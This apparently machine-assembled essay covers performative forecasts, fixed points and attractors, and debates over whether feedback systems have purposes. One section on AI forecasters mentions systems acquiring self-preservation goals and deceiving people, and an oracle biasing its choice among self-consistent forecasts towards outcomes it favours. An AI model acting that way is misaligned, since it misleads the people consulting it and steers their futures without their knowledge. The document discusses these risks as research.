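# Attractors and goals: does a forecaster that revises until its forecast is self-consistent have a purpose?

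## What does it mean for a forecaster to revise for its own effects?

Some forecasts influence the events they are about, and machine learning researchers call these forecasts performative. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the examples of economic forecasts that move market prices, election forecasts that change who turns out to vote, and climate forecasts that shape policies and so later affect the weather. A forecaster who expects a reaction can try to allow for it by working out what would happen if the forecast were published, changing the forecast to match, and repeating this until nothing needs changing. Events then tend to turn out as forecast. It is unclear whether such a forecaster is pursuing the future it arrives at, or whether its calculation simply stops there.

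The standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from the American sociologist Merton (1948). In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, he imagined the Last National Bank, which is solvent in 1932 until a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others into joining, and by the end of the second day the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief about a situation that provokes behaviour that makes it true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the term more loosely for any forecast that causes itself to be correct. This looser definition suits probabilities better, since a forecast of 40% is seldom simply false when it is made.

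A self-defeating forecast instead leads people to act in ways that make it wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections leads policy makers to introduce social distancing or vaccination, which prevents many of the infections. Digital services produce both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click. It also describes a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills with drivers who saw the prediction.

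The bank and the road differ in how people respond to what they expect others to do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) calls people who do the same as they expect of others "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a jam.

Merton thought these effects were peculiar to human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026), an article in the philosophy of science, extends them to agents in general, on the grounds that anything with beliefs and goals can change its behaviour on hearing a prediction, and humans just happen to be the agents involved so far. On either view, the goals that drive the effect belong to the audience, so nothing yet follows about whether the forecaster has goals.

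### The reaction function and the gap

The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that an event has after a forecaster announces probability p for it. For the comet, f is flat because the announcement doesn't change the probability. The function rises with p if the audience consists of trackers and falls if it consists of hermits.

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after the forecaster announces it. This means that f(p) = p, where f(p) is the probability of the event after the announcement. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Any other forecast is off by f(p) − p.

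Suppose a newspaper forecasts a bank run with probability p, and its readers' reactions make the actual chance of a run f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of zero leaves a 0.2 chance of a run, and each 0.1 added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.05. The newspaper's first guess is 0.8. If it printed that, some readers would withdraw their money, but the chance of a run would be only 0.6. So the newspaper revises its forecast to 0.6, finds that the chance would then be 0.5, and revises again.

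| Forecast p | Chance of a run after the announcement, f(p) | Gap, f(p) − p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | −0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The gap here equals −0.5 × (p − 0.4), so each revision moves the forecast half the remaining distance to 0.4. Starting from 0.8, the forecast after n revisions is 0.4 + 0.4 × (1/2)ⁿ, which never equals 0.4 but is within 0.0004 of it after ten revisions. A first guess of zero rises towards 0.4 through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. A more cautious paper might close only half the gap each time, going from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.625, and its forecast would also approach 0.4.

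In ordinary speech, "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" describe whether the audience's reaction makes the event more or less likely. Self-consistency concerns whether the forecast matches the probability it brings about. Boeken and colleagues formally define a self-defeating forecast as one that differs from that probability. By their definition, the forecast of 0.8 in this example is self-defeating, even though publishing it makes a run more likely than publishing 0.6 would.

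Some reaction functions have no self-consistent forecast. In a deliberately crude model of the Covid case, Boeken and colleagues assume that policy makers impose distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and that distancing always works. Distancing then prevents the outbreak whenever the forecast is above one half, and the outbreak happens otherwise. A more gradual response can have a self-consistent forecast. If f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, that forecast is 0.6, and revision from 0.8 gives 0.5, 0.65, 0.575 and so on, alternating below and above 0.6 as it converges. The shape of f determines whether a self-consistent forecast exists and whether revision converges to it.

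A forecaster can revise in public or in private. A newspaper revises in public when it prints 0.8, watches what its readers do, and prints a lower figure the next week in response. A forecaster who already knows f can work through the whole sequence before publishing and announce only the last number. Readers then never see a forecast fail, because the only figure they get is one that their own reaction will confirm. This private kind of revision most invites talk of purpose.

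The idea grew out of a worry that the revisions would never end. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the regress behind this pessimism: the forecaster adjusts for the public's reaction, then the public reacts to the adjusted forecast and falsifies it again. In 1954 they had shown that a correct public forecast can nevertheless exist. They wrote again in 1965 because the philosopher Roger Buck had taken them to mean that a forecaster catches up with the public after a long run of failures. But a self-consistent forecast can exist without anyone revising their way to it, and it can sometimes be calculated directly, as when solving 0.2 + 0.5p = p gives p = 0.4.

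### Attractors and basins

An attractor is a state that a process approaches from nearby starting points and returns to after small disturbances. In the newspaper example, 0.4 is an attractor because revision brings the forecast back to 0.4 if something moves it to 0.45. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. The basin of 0.4 is the whole range from 0 to 1.

Other audiences produce several attractors. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run, with the reaction function

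f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts would come true. Revision moves a first guess of 0.55 down to about 0.54 and then on towards 0.1, while a first guess of 0.65 moves up to about 0.66 and then on towards 0.9. The forecast 0.6 is self-consistent but isn't an attractor, because the slightest disturbance sends the process away from it. It marks the border between the two basins. Two newspapers that know their readers equally well could therefore start ten points apart and end up announcing 0.1 and 0.9, and both forecasts would come true.

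The depositors would presumably prefer the first newspaper, but self-consistency is only a standard of accuracy. Perdomo makes the general point that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes they help to cause. Those outcomes may be poor, and in some cases the predictions explain none of the variation in people's outcomes.

### Predictors in place of agents

This matters more now that AI systems do some of the forecasting, since nobody doubts that human forecasters have purposes. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament on a leading forecasting platform, for the first time, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People also act on these systems' forecasts. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI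 to predict the future* that customers already use its system when making trading decisions, and the company has also worked for the British government.

Some researchers have also proposed basing AI safety on prediction. Systems that plan and act can acquire goals that nobody gave them, such as keeping themselves running, and may deceive people in pursuit of those goals. A system that only answered questions about the world might avoid the danger and still be useful. The older version of this idea is oracle AI, which Oesterheld and colleagues describe as a system that makes forecasts but does not autonomously pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a successor called Scientist AI, which would assist human researchers and serve as a check on AI systems that act.

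The research organisation LawZero is trying to build an AI that keeps its intelligence but has less of the other two components of agency, which are the range of actions open to a system and goal-directedness. This division comes from LawZero's non-technical account, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. It counts a system as goal-directed if the system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its observations has no such preference, though its designers could give it one by counting one class double.

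Forecasts that have effects of their own don't fit easily into this scheme, as Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge. A predictor that ignores its influence will make systematic errors, but one that takes its influence into account may have an incentive to choose outputs that make themselves come true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, answer that a predictor can foresee the effects of a prediction without making the prediction for the sake of those effects. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and they rely on a special training method to keep it that way.

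Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries that an oracle may have several self-consistent answers to choose from. He does not object to influence itself, because people consult an oracle so that its answer can influence them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, her investors will read the reply, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. Her question does not determine which number she should get, but the choice affects her future. Heitzig fears that a capable system could learn to bias this choice towards outcomes it happens to favour.

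An online essay, *Predictors as Agents*, argued that a powerful predictor would report whichever self-consistent forecast it could score best on, and so would push the world towards predictable futures. Its author has since withdrawn the argument. If a model gives one self-consistent forecast 70% of the weight and another 30%, the two outcomes occur in those proportions, so training has no error to correct, even if the rarer outcome is easier to predict. The author still expects simpler forecasts to carry more weight because of how models learn, but this is a weaker bias than the essay first described.

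### Three claims about the same process

It is easy to slide between three different claims about the newspaper that settles on 0.4:

- The process ends at a certain future, one in which the bank has a 40% chance of a run.
- The process aims at being self-consistent. It moves as it does because moving closes the gap.
- The process prefers that future to others, and would favour a 40% chance of a run over a 30% or a 60% chance.

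The dispute is about which of these is true of forecast revision. The process ends at 0.4 because of arithmetic, and the same kind of arithmetic describes processes that nobody would say have aims. Suppose a patient takes 0.2 milligrams of a drug every day, and the body clears half of the drug in the blood between doses. If the blood contains 0.8 milligrams just after one dose, it contains 0.6 after the next, then 0.5, then 0.45, approaching 0.4. These are the same numbers as in the newspaper example, but the bloodstream is not trying to reach any of them.

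The newspaper doesn't seem to prefer 0.4 in particular. If its readers became more nervous, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the same procedure would lead to a forecast of 0.6. It also shows no preference between the two attractors in the bank example, since it ends at 0.1 from one first guess and at 0.9 from another. If it reported 0.1 whatever its first guess, that would need explaining, and a preference would be one possible explanation.

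The aim of being self-consistent is harder to judge. It fits the way the forecast follows the readers from 0.4 to 0.6, but the drug level shifts in the same way if the daily dose rises to 0.3 milligrams. The newspaper works out f(p), compares it with p, and moves by the difference, while the body makes no such comparison. Since the two sequences have the same numbers, any case for the newspaper having an aim has to rest on that comparison.

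## Why was negative feedback called purpose, and does a ball in a bowl refute the idea?

A newspaper revising its forecast compares the figure it would print with what would happen if it printed that figure, then adjusts the figure to close the gap. In 1943 a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer described purpose in a very similar way. They argued that a system behaves purposefully when its distance from a goal governs what it does next. But the motion of a ball in a bowl also depends on its distance from the bottom, and nobody thinks the ball has the purpose of getting there.

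### The 1943 account

The idea came from work on anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, they realised that a machine could behave as a human operator would only if it was goal-directed, which meant building it around negative feedback. Their co-author, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, had worked at Harvard with Walter Cannon, who studied how the body regulates itself.

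In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable in science again. Teleology is the study of ends or purposes, and *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to the philosopher Christian Wolff, who coined it in 1728. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought scientists had come to distrust teleology mainly because it seemed to require causes that come later than their effects. They proposed to keep purpose without the backward causation. A torpedo that homes in on a ship responds at each moment to signals reaching it then, so its future impact doesn't have to cause anything.

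They looked at objects only from the outside and counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. This covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it with a series of questions, each applied only to behaviour that got a "yes" to the one before.

| Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the object supply the energy for its own output? | Active, such as a torpedo | Passive, such as a thrown object or a soaring bird |
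| Does the behaviour aim at a goal? | Purposeful, such as reaching for a glass of water | Random, such as a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal correct it along the way? | Feedback, such as a machine steering towards a moving light | Non-feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog |
| Does it aim at where the goal will be? | Predictive, such as a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive, such as an amoeba following whatever attracts it |

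Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. They admit that this is vague, but keep the notion of purpose because people know it from their own voluntary actions. For example, someone who lifts a glass to drink chooses the drink rather than a sequence of muscle contractions.

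Some machines are not purposeful in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but it does not move towards any particular final state. A gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because the mechanism itself steers it towards the target.

Negative feedback guides the torpedo. In this kind of feedback, the margin of error between an object and its goal controls the object's behaviour, and signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go past it. Engineers also used "feedback" more broadly, for any machine that returns some of its output as input, including amplifiers in which the returned signal adds to the original. By the end of the paper, "teleological" means controlled by negative feedback.

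The paper isn't quite consistent about feedback. It requires negative feedback for all purposeful behaviour, yet it includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the strike. Presumably the snake qualifies because it saw the frog before it moved, since the paper requires signals from the goal only "at some time".

Feedback can also make errors larger. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further on the other side, and swing more and more widely. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared this with the movements of patients whose cerebellum is diseased, and the comparison was their best evidence that one theory could cover machines and animals. Such a patient appears normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings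 more and more as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

Prediction comes last in the scheme, as a refinement of feedback. An amoeba follows its source without predicting, while a cat makes a first-order prediction by running towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. The cat and the thrower both predict in order to achieve something else, and none of the classes obviously fits a forecaster whose only output is the forecast.

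### Taylor's criticism

Few philosophers criticized the paper until Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) made its ideas famous. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, then examined its definitions. He observed that they would count a still object as behaving if other things moved around it. He also noted that the paper defines a goal in terms of "correlation" but never explains the word. In its ordinary sense, he wrote, the word covers the hands of a clock, which are correlated with each other. This is awkward for the paper because it uses the clock as an example of a machine without a purpose.

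His most serious worry was that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo explodes against a hull, and then its pieces sink to the seabed. If the goal is whatever final condition the process reaches, the only reason to choose the explosion over the pieces on the seabed seems to be that the navy wanted to sink the ship.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They described a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and asked whether the analysis of its behaviour would differ in any important way if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses this question as one of its epigraphs.

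The example is persuasive up to a point. If the man dodges left, either car turns left, and an observer who wants to survive will treat them alike. But it doesn't resolve the worry about human purposes, because somebody presumably built the driverless car to kill people. It also leaves open what purposive behaviour is, if it isn't this kind of pursuit. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic had never given his own view, and he accepted the complaint. He then explained purpose in terms of desires and beliefs, which need not be conscious or explicit. On that view, neither the torpedo nor the ball has a purpose, because neither has desires.

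### The ball in the bowl

The objection doesn't depend on a theory of desire. Suppose that having a goal means being arranged so that deviations from some state cause changes that reduce them. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. If someone nudges it in any direction, it comes back, and the further up the side it starts, the harder the slope pushes it. The ball therefore meets this definition. But the ball isn't trying to get anywhere, so the definition must be wrong, or at least incomplete.

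In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau illustrates the objection with a marble in a bowl, which he calls a familiar example, and a pendulum that returns to rest after gusts of wind. He says the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel had already tried to exclude the simple pendulum from the goal-directed systems in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and *Teleology Revisited* (1977). At least one cyberneticist seems to have seen no problem. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes a future president of the American Society for Cybernetics who thought purposeful behaviour was no harder to explain than a drop of water sliding down a slope.

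Nagel refused to accept that the ball has a goal, because "goal-directed" would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that the definition would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. If a thermostat with a damaged sensor is set to 20 degrees but keeps the room at 12, we would want to say that it is failing to reach 20, but by this definition its goal is 12. Bedau also rejects the idea that a system has goals only if somebody takes an interest in it, since organisms that nobody has discovered still have goals.

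The 1943 paper already answers this objection, because it counts only active behaviour as purposeful. A push lifts the ball up the side of the bowl, and the energy of that push carries it back down. Under the first question in the table, the ball's behaviour is therefore passive, like that of a thrown object. The ball is a better objection to later accounts that kept the tendency to return but dropped the requirement that the energy come from the object itself.

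As Rosenblueth and colleagues state it, though, the energy requirement excludes too much. Under it, a soaring bird is passive, because the energy comes from the air and stays outside the bird. A hawk circling on rising air to look for food would then have no purpose in circling. The same problem arises for the float valve in a toilet cistern, which *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as its basic example of a feedback device, because the valve only controls the flow and the pressure comes from the water main. It would be better to require only that the energy for the correction come from somewhere other than the disturbance, which would include the hawk and the cistern but still exclude the ball.

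### Plasticity, persistence and independent variables

Most philosophers who built on the cybernetic idea tried to define goals by patterns of behaviour, without mentioning energy. Bedau lists works by Nagel and R. B. Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) as examples. These philosophers identified goal-directed behaviour by two signs, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that end.

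Nagel's example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys adjust how fast they remove water from the blood, its muscles adjust how fast they release water into it, and the concentration returns to about 90%. This behaviour is plastic and persistent, but so is the ball's. The ball reaches the bottom by many routes and returns after a nudge. Nagel conceded that both signs appear in nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

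He therefore added the condition that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. A ball in an ideal bowl fails this condition because its position determines the slope under it, and the slope determines the force that pushes it back.

Nagel didn't make it clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau tries out several readings:

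- If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes the length of the band and cannot be worked out from gravity alone.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back to the centre.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so does the blood. The kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other.
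- If the disturbance must be independent of the correction, every pendulum fails, but so does any system that corrects well. Good correction consists in matching the disturbance.

In 1977 Nagel answered this last difficulty by discounting any match that the system itself brings about. His example was James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two metal balls on arms spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. If the governor is disconnected, no law of nature links the spread of its arms to the speed of the engine, so the connection exists only because of how the parts fit together. With the ball, Nagel thought, the connection follows from the laws of nature alone.

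Bedau replies that the bowl is a structure too. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, the ball no longer returns, so the balance between disturbance and correction also depended on how the parts fitted together. He is right that gravity doesn't keep a ball in place without a bowl, but his reply leaves out a difference between the two cases. A disconnected governor still has its arms, which can stand at any angle while the engine runs at any speed. Breaking the bowl leaves no correcting part behind, because the restoring force was never a separate part with its own settings.

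The philosopher R. Van Gulick proposed that in a system with a goal, the link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, in air whose temperature depends on the number of cars on the Golden Gate Bridge. Despite these complications, it is still a pendulum and has no goal.

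The contraption shows that complexity alone does not give a system a goal, but none of its added machinery responds to the position of the bob. If a camera tracked the bob and a circuit changed the magnet's current to bring the bob back to a chosen spot, it would be far less obvious that the system had no goal, even though the circuit could be much simpler than Bedau's arrangement with the bridge.

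### A lasting push on a ball and a room

A thermostat is an everyday example of such a circuit, and we can use some numbers to see where it differs from a ball in a bowl. If a small ball weighing one newton sits in a round bowl with a radius of ten centimetres, the slope near the bottom pushes it back with about 0.1 newtons for every centimetre of displacement. In a room where each kilowatt of heating keeps the air ten degrees warmer than outside, a heater running at a constant 1.5 kilowatts keeps the room at 20°C when it is 5°C outside.

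A brief disturbance is not enough to tell a room with a thermostat from a ball in a bowl, because both recover from it. If someone flicks the ball, it returns to the bottom. In the same way, if someone opens a window for five minutes in a room whose heater has no thermostat and runs at constant output, the room cools and then warms up to 20°C again.

A lasting disturbance is more revealing. If a fan blows on the ball with a steady force of 0.1 newtons, the ball moves one centimetre from the bottom and stays there until the fan stops. Similarly, if the temperature outside drops to −5°C and stays there, the room with the constant heater cools by the full ten degrees, to 10°C.

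Now add a thermostat that supplies an extra three kilowatts for every degree by which the room is below 20°C. (Many household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but the average effect is similar.) If the room ends up e degrees too cold, the heater is running at 1.5 + 3e kilowatts, so the temperature of the room satisfies

20 − e = −5 + 10 × (1.5 + 3e).

This gives e = 10/31, or about 0.3. The room settles at about 19.7°C, and the heater now runs at nearly 2.5 kilowatts. The thermostat has removed about 97% of the effect of the cold.

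The small remaining error does not distinguish a thermostat from a ball in a bowl, because a steep enough bowl resists a steady push as well as any thermostat does. For example, a bowl with a radius of one centimetre would hold the ball to within a millimetre of the bottom against the same fan.

The ball and the heater differ in how the correction comes about. The extra kilowatt came from the heater, not the cold night, and the heater increased its output because the thermostat registered a fall in temperature. If a lamp warms only the sensor, by three degrees, the heater cuts back and the room settles at about 17°C when the weather is again 5°C. If someone turns the dial to 22, the room warms to almost 22°C in the same weather. The lamp's effect has no equivalent in the ball and bowl, because no part of either registers where the ball is. The nearest thing to turning the dial is moving the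 bowl.

### Powers on sensing and reference values

William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, built a theory of behaviour on these differences. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978), he describes a control system as acting to keep what it senses at a reference value, varying its output as much as necessary. A thermostat keeps its sensor at 20°C, and the room only incidentally, so heat from the lamp can leave the room colder than that.

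He measures the strength of the correction by the loop gain, which is the change in output for each unit of change in the input, multiplied by the change in input that each unit of output causes. The thermostat above supplies three kilowatts less for each degree of warming, and each kilowatt adds ten degrees, so its loop gain is −30. The minus sign means that the feedback opposes the disturbance. At this gain, 1/31 of the disturbance remains, which is the 0.3 degrees.

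A strong controller has to act gradually. If this thermostat switched the heater straight to the calculated output each time the room settled, each swing would be thirty times larger than the last, until the heater reached its limits. Powers shows that such a loop can still settle if each step moves the output only a small part of the way to the calculated value, here less than 2/31, or about 6%. The patient whose hand shakes as the glass nears his mouth has a fault of the same general kind.

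Powers's experiments measured loop gain in people. A practised subject held a control stick and watched a bar of light on a screen. The bar's height depended on the stick and on a hidden, slowly varying random disturbance. When Powers asked the subject to hold the bar level with a row of dots, the bar strayed by only about 2% of the screen's height. The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation usually above 0.99. He estimated that most practised subjects had a negative loop gain with a magnitude of at least 30, the same as the thermostat's.

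These figures also explain why Nagel had such trouble. In a system that controls well, the disturbance and the correction are about as far from independent as two quantities can be. The reference value, however, is independent of the disturbance, as Powers (1993) stresses in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*. When the subjects chose a different height for the bar, they held it there equally well. They had chosen that height before the disturbance began, and neither the instructions nor the apparatus specified it, so it must have come from the subjects, whereas a thermostat's owner sets its reference value. Powers thought that in living things the reference value is what people ordinarily call a purpose.

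Another experiment put four bars on the screen. The stick moved all of them, and a separate random number disturbed each one. The subject picked one bar to hold steady. To find out which, Powers compared each bar's actual variation with the variation expected if the stick's movements had nothing to do with the disturbances. The chosen bar varied far less than expected. When Powers covered that bar with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect.

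For the ball in the bowl, covering up the variable with cardboard is a more important check than comparing variations. The comparison might well suggest that the bowl controls the ball's position, since the ball moves much less than it would on a flat table. But there is no way to cover up the ball's position without disturbing the bowl or the ball. Powers made this check a required part of his test because a system must sense whatever it controls.

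His requirement of a reference value is harder to apply. A cruise control stores the desired speed as an electrical signal and subtracts the actual speed from it, so the reference value and the comparison are both easy to identify. Watt's governor doesn't store a desired speed. The speed at which it settles depends on the weight of its metal balls and the layout of its linkage, and the comparison happens in the balance between the balls' weight and their tendency to fly outwards. If a speed set this way counts as a reference value, it's not clear why the lowest point of the bowl doesn't. Adjusting the governor changes the speed at which it settles, but tilting the bowl also changes where the ball settles.

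Sensing and the energy requirement that the 1943 paper introduced are therefore mostly what distinguish a simple device, such as a governor, from a ball in a bowl. The governor's arms respond to the engine's speed and move a valve that admits steam. We can see this difference without settling whether the governor has a reference value.

### Must a goal be good for something?

Bedau thinks it is a mistake to look for such features. On his view the ball has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value, meaning that it doesn't serve anything with interests of its own. By contrast, a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. A plant has interests because water makes it better off, but the whirlpool in a draining bath has none, even though it also needs water to keep going.

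Bedau supports this with two examples that add value to the ball without changing how it moves. In one, a creature has a marble in a bowl inside its head, which helps it keep its balance. In the other, people put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how steady the surface is. The marble now has a function and is part of a system with a goal, so he concludes that the value must have made the difference.

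But the creature adds feedback as well as value. For the organ to help it balance, something in the creature has to register where the marble is and move its muscles accordingly. The people with the instrument likewise look at the marble and act on what they see. In both cases Bedau has put the marble inside the kind of feedback loop Powers describes. He anticipates the objection that the larger system is what matters, and replies that a solar system could contain a marble and a bowl without acquiring a goal. This shows that being part of a large, complicated system isn't enough, but since a solar system isn't a control system, it doesn't show that being part of a control system isn't enough. In a note he writes that his conclusions also apply to accounts based on feedback loops, but the paper's detailed counterexamples are all to definitions based on outward behaviour.

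We can separate the two explanations with cases that have one ingredient without the other. A pond that returns to the level of its outlet after rain may be good for the reeds around it, but it isn't aiming at that level. This is consistent with Bedau's view, because he treats value as necessary for a goal but not sufficient. A control system that benefits nothing is a harder case for him. Suppose minerals on a lifeless planet happened to form a working thermostat, with a sensor, a heat source and a valve between them, that kept a cave at 20°C. Nobody built it and nothing benefits from it. It is a control system by Powers's criteria, but it has no goal by Bedau's. An ordinary thermostat in an abandoned house could still have a goal on Bedau's view, because he also allows for cases in which somebody merely intended the result to be of value.

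Intuitions about the cave differ, and no measurement of the thermostat would settle the matter. Someone predicting what will happen when the cave cools has reason to side with Powers, since the prediction doesn't depend on who benefits. But there is reason to side with Bedau when judging whether a system has failed. A thermostat with a damaged sensor still keeps the sensor's reading at 20°C, and calling it faulty seems to require an idea of what it was supposed to do for somebody.

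### What the ball lacks

The ball does refute the view that a tendency to return to some state is enough for a goal. It doesn't refute the 1943 account, which excluded passive objects from the start, and it doesn't refute Powers. Taken together, the replies name five things that a goal-directed system might have and a ball in a bowl doesn't:

- A separate source of energy: the correction runs on energy that the disturbance did not supply.
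- A detachable correction: if someone disconnects the part that does the correcting, it still exists and can take any setting, whatever the controlled variable is doing.
- A sensed variable: some part of the system registers the thing it keeps steady, and blocking or fooling that part spoils the correction.
- A reference value: the system compares what it senses with a value inside it, and changing that value changes where the system settles, even if the surroundings stay the same.
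- A beneficiary: the result is good for something with interests of its own, or somebody intended it to be.

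## Where does repeated revision settle, and what decides it?

Where repeated revision settles depends on the shape of the reaction function, much as where a ball comes to rest depends on the shape of the bowl. It also depends on the first guess, how much of the gap between forecast and outcome the forecaster closes each time, and the method of calculation. Revision can fail to settle even when a self-consistent forecast exists.

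### Why a self-consistent forecast usually exists

Two papers proved in 1954 that a public forecast can come true despite the public's reaction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the price of a commodity, which depends on what its suppliers expect the price to be. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both proofs assume that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Under this assumption, at least one forecast is self-consistent.

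Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by imagining a pencil drawing the graph of f inside a square. The forecast p runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, and the outcome f(p) runs up the side. A diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the points where f(p) = p. The graph starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. To draw it without leaving the paper, the pencil must touch the diagonal.

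The same argument works with the gap. At p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because no probability is below 0, and at p = 1 it can't be positive. If it changes continuously in between, it must be zero somewhere. The diagram no longer works when the forecast covers several outcomes, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for any number of outcomes.

If f is not continuous, a self-consistent forecast may not exist. In the crude Covid model, where distancing begins as soon as the forecast passes one half, f drops from 1 to 0 at that point, so its graph jumps over the diagonal without meeting it. Uncertainty can also cause this problem. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster relies on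 a very narrow class of data.

Even where a self-consistent forecast exists, a forecaster may have no way to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would need to know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The self-consistent forecast depends on how much people trust it. For the newspaper whose readers react according to f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, it is 0.4, but if the forecast moved readers only half as much, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.25p, it would be about 0.27.

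### Why revision can miss it

Suppose a traffic service announces the probability p of a jam on a road, and drivers react so strongly that the actual probability is f(p) = 1 − p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5. If the service starts with 0.2, more drivers take the road and the chance of a jam becomes 0.8. If it revises its forecast to 0.8, drivers stay away and the chance falls back to 0.2. The forecast alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever and never gets closer to 0.5.

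Moving half-way fixes this. The gap at 0.2 is 0.6, so the service adds 0.3 and arrives at 0.5, where the gap is zero. More generally, a forecaster can close a share λ of the gap each time, so that

new forecast = p + λ(f(p) − p).

QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior*, an introduction to how economists model beliefs, calls this a relaxation algorithm. For the traffic service, different values of λ give these sequences:

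| Share of the gap closed, λ | Next four forecasts after 0.2 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 |
| 3/4 | 0.65, 0.425, 0.538, 0.481 |
| 1/2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.35, 0.425, 0.463, 0.481 |

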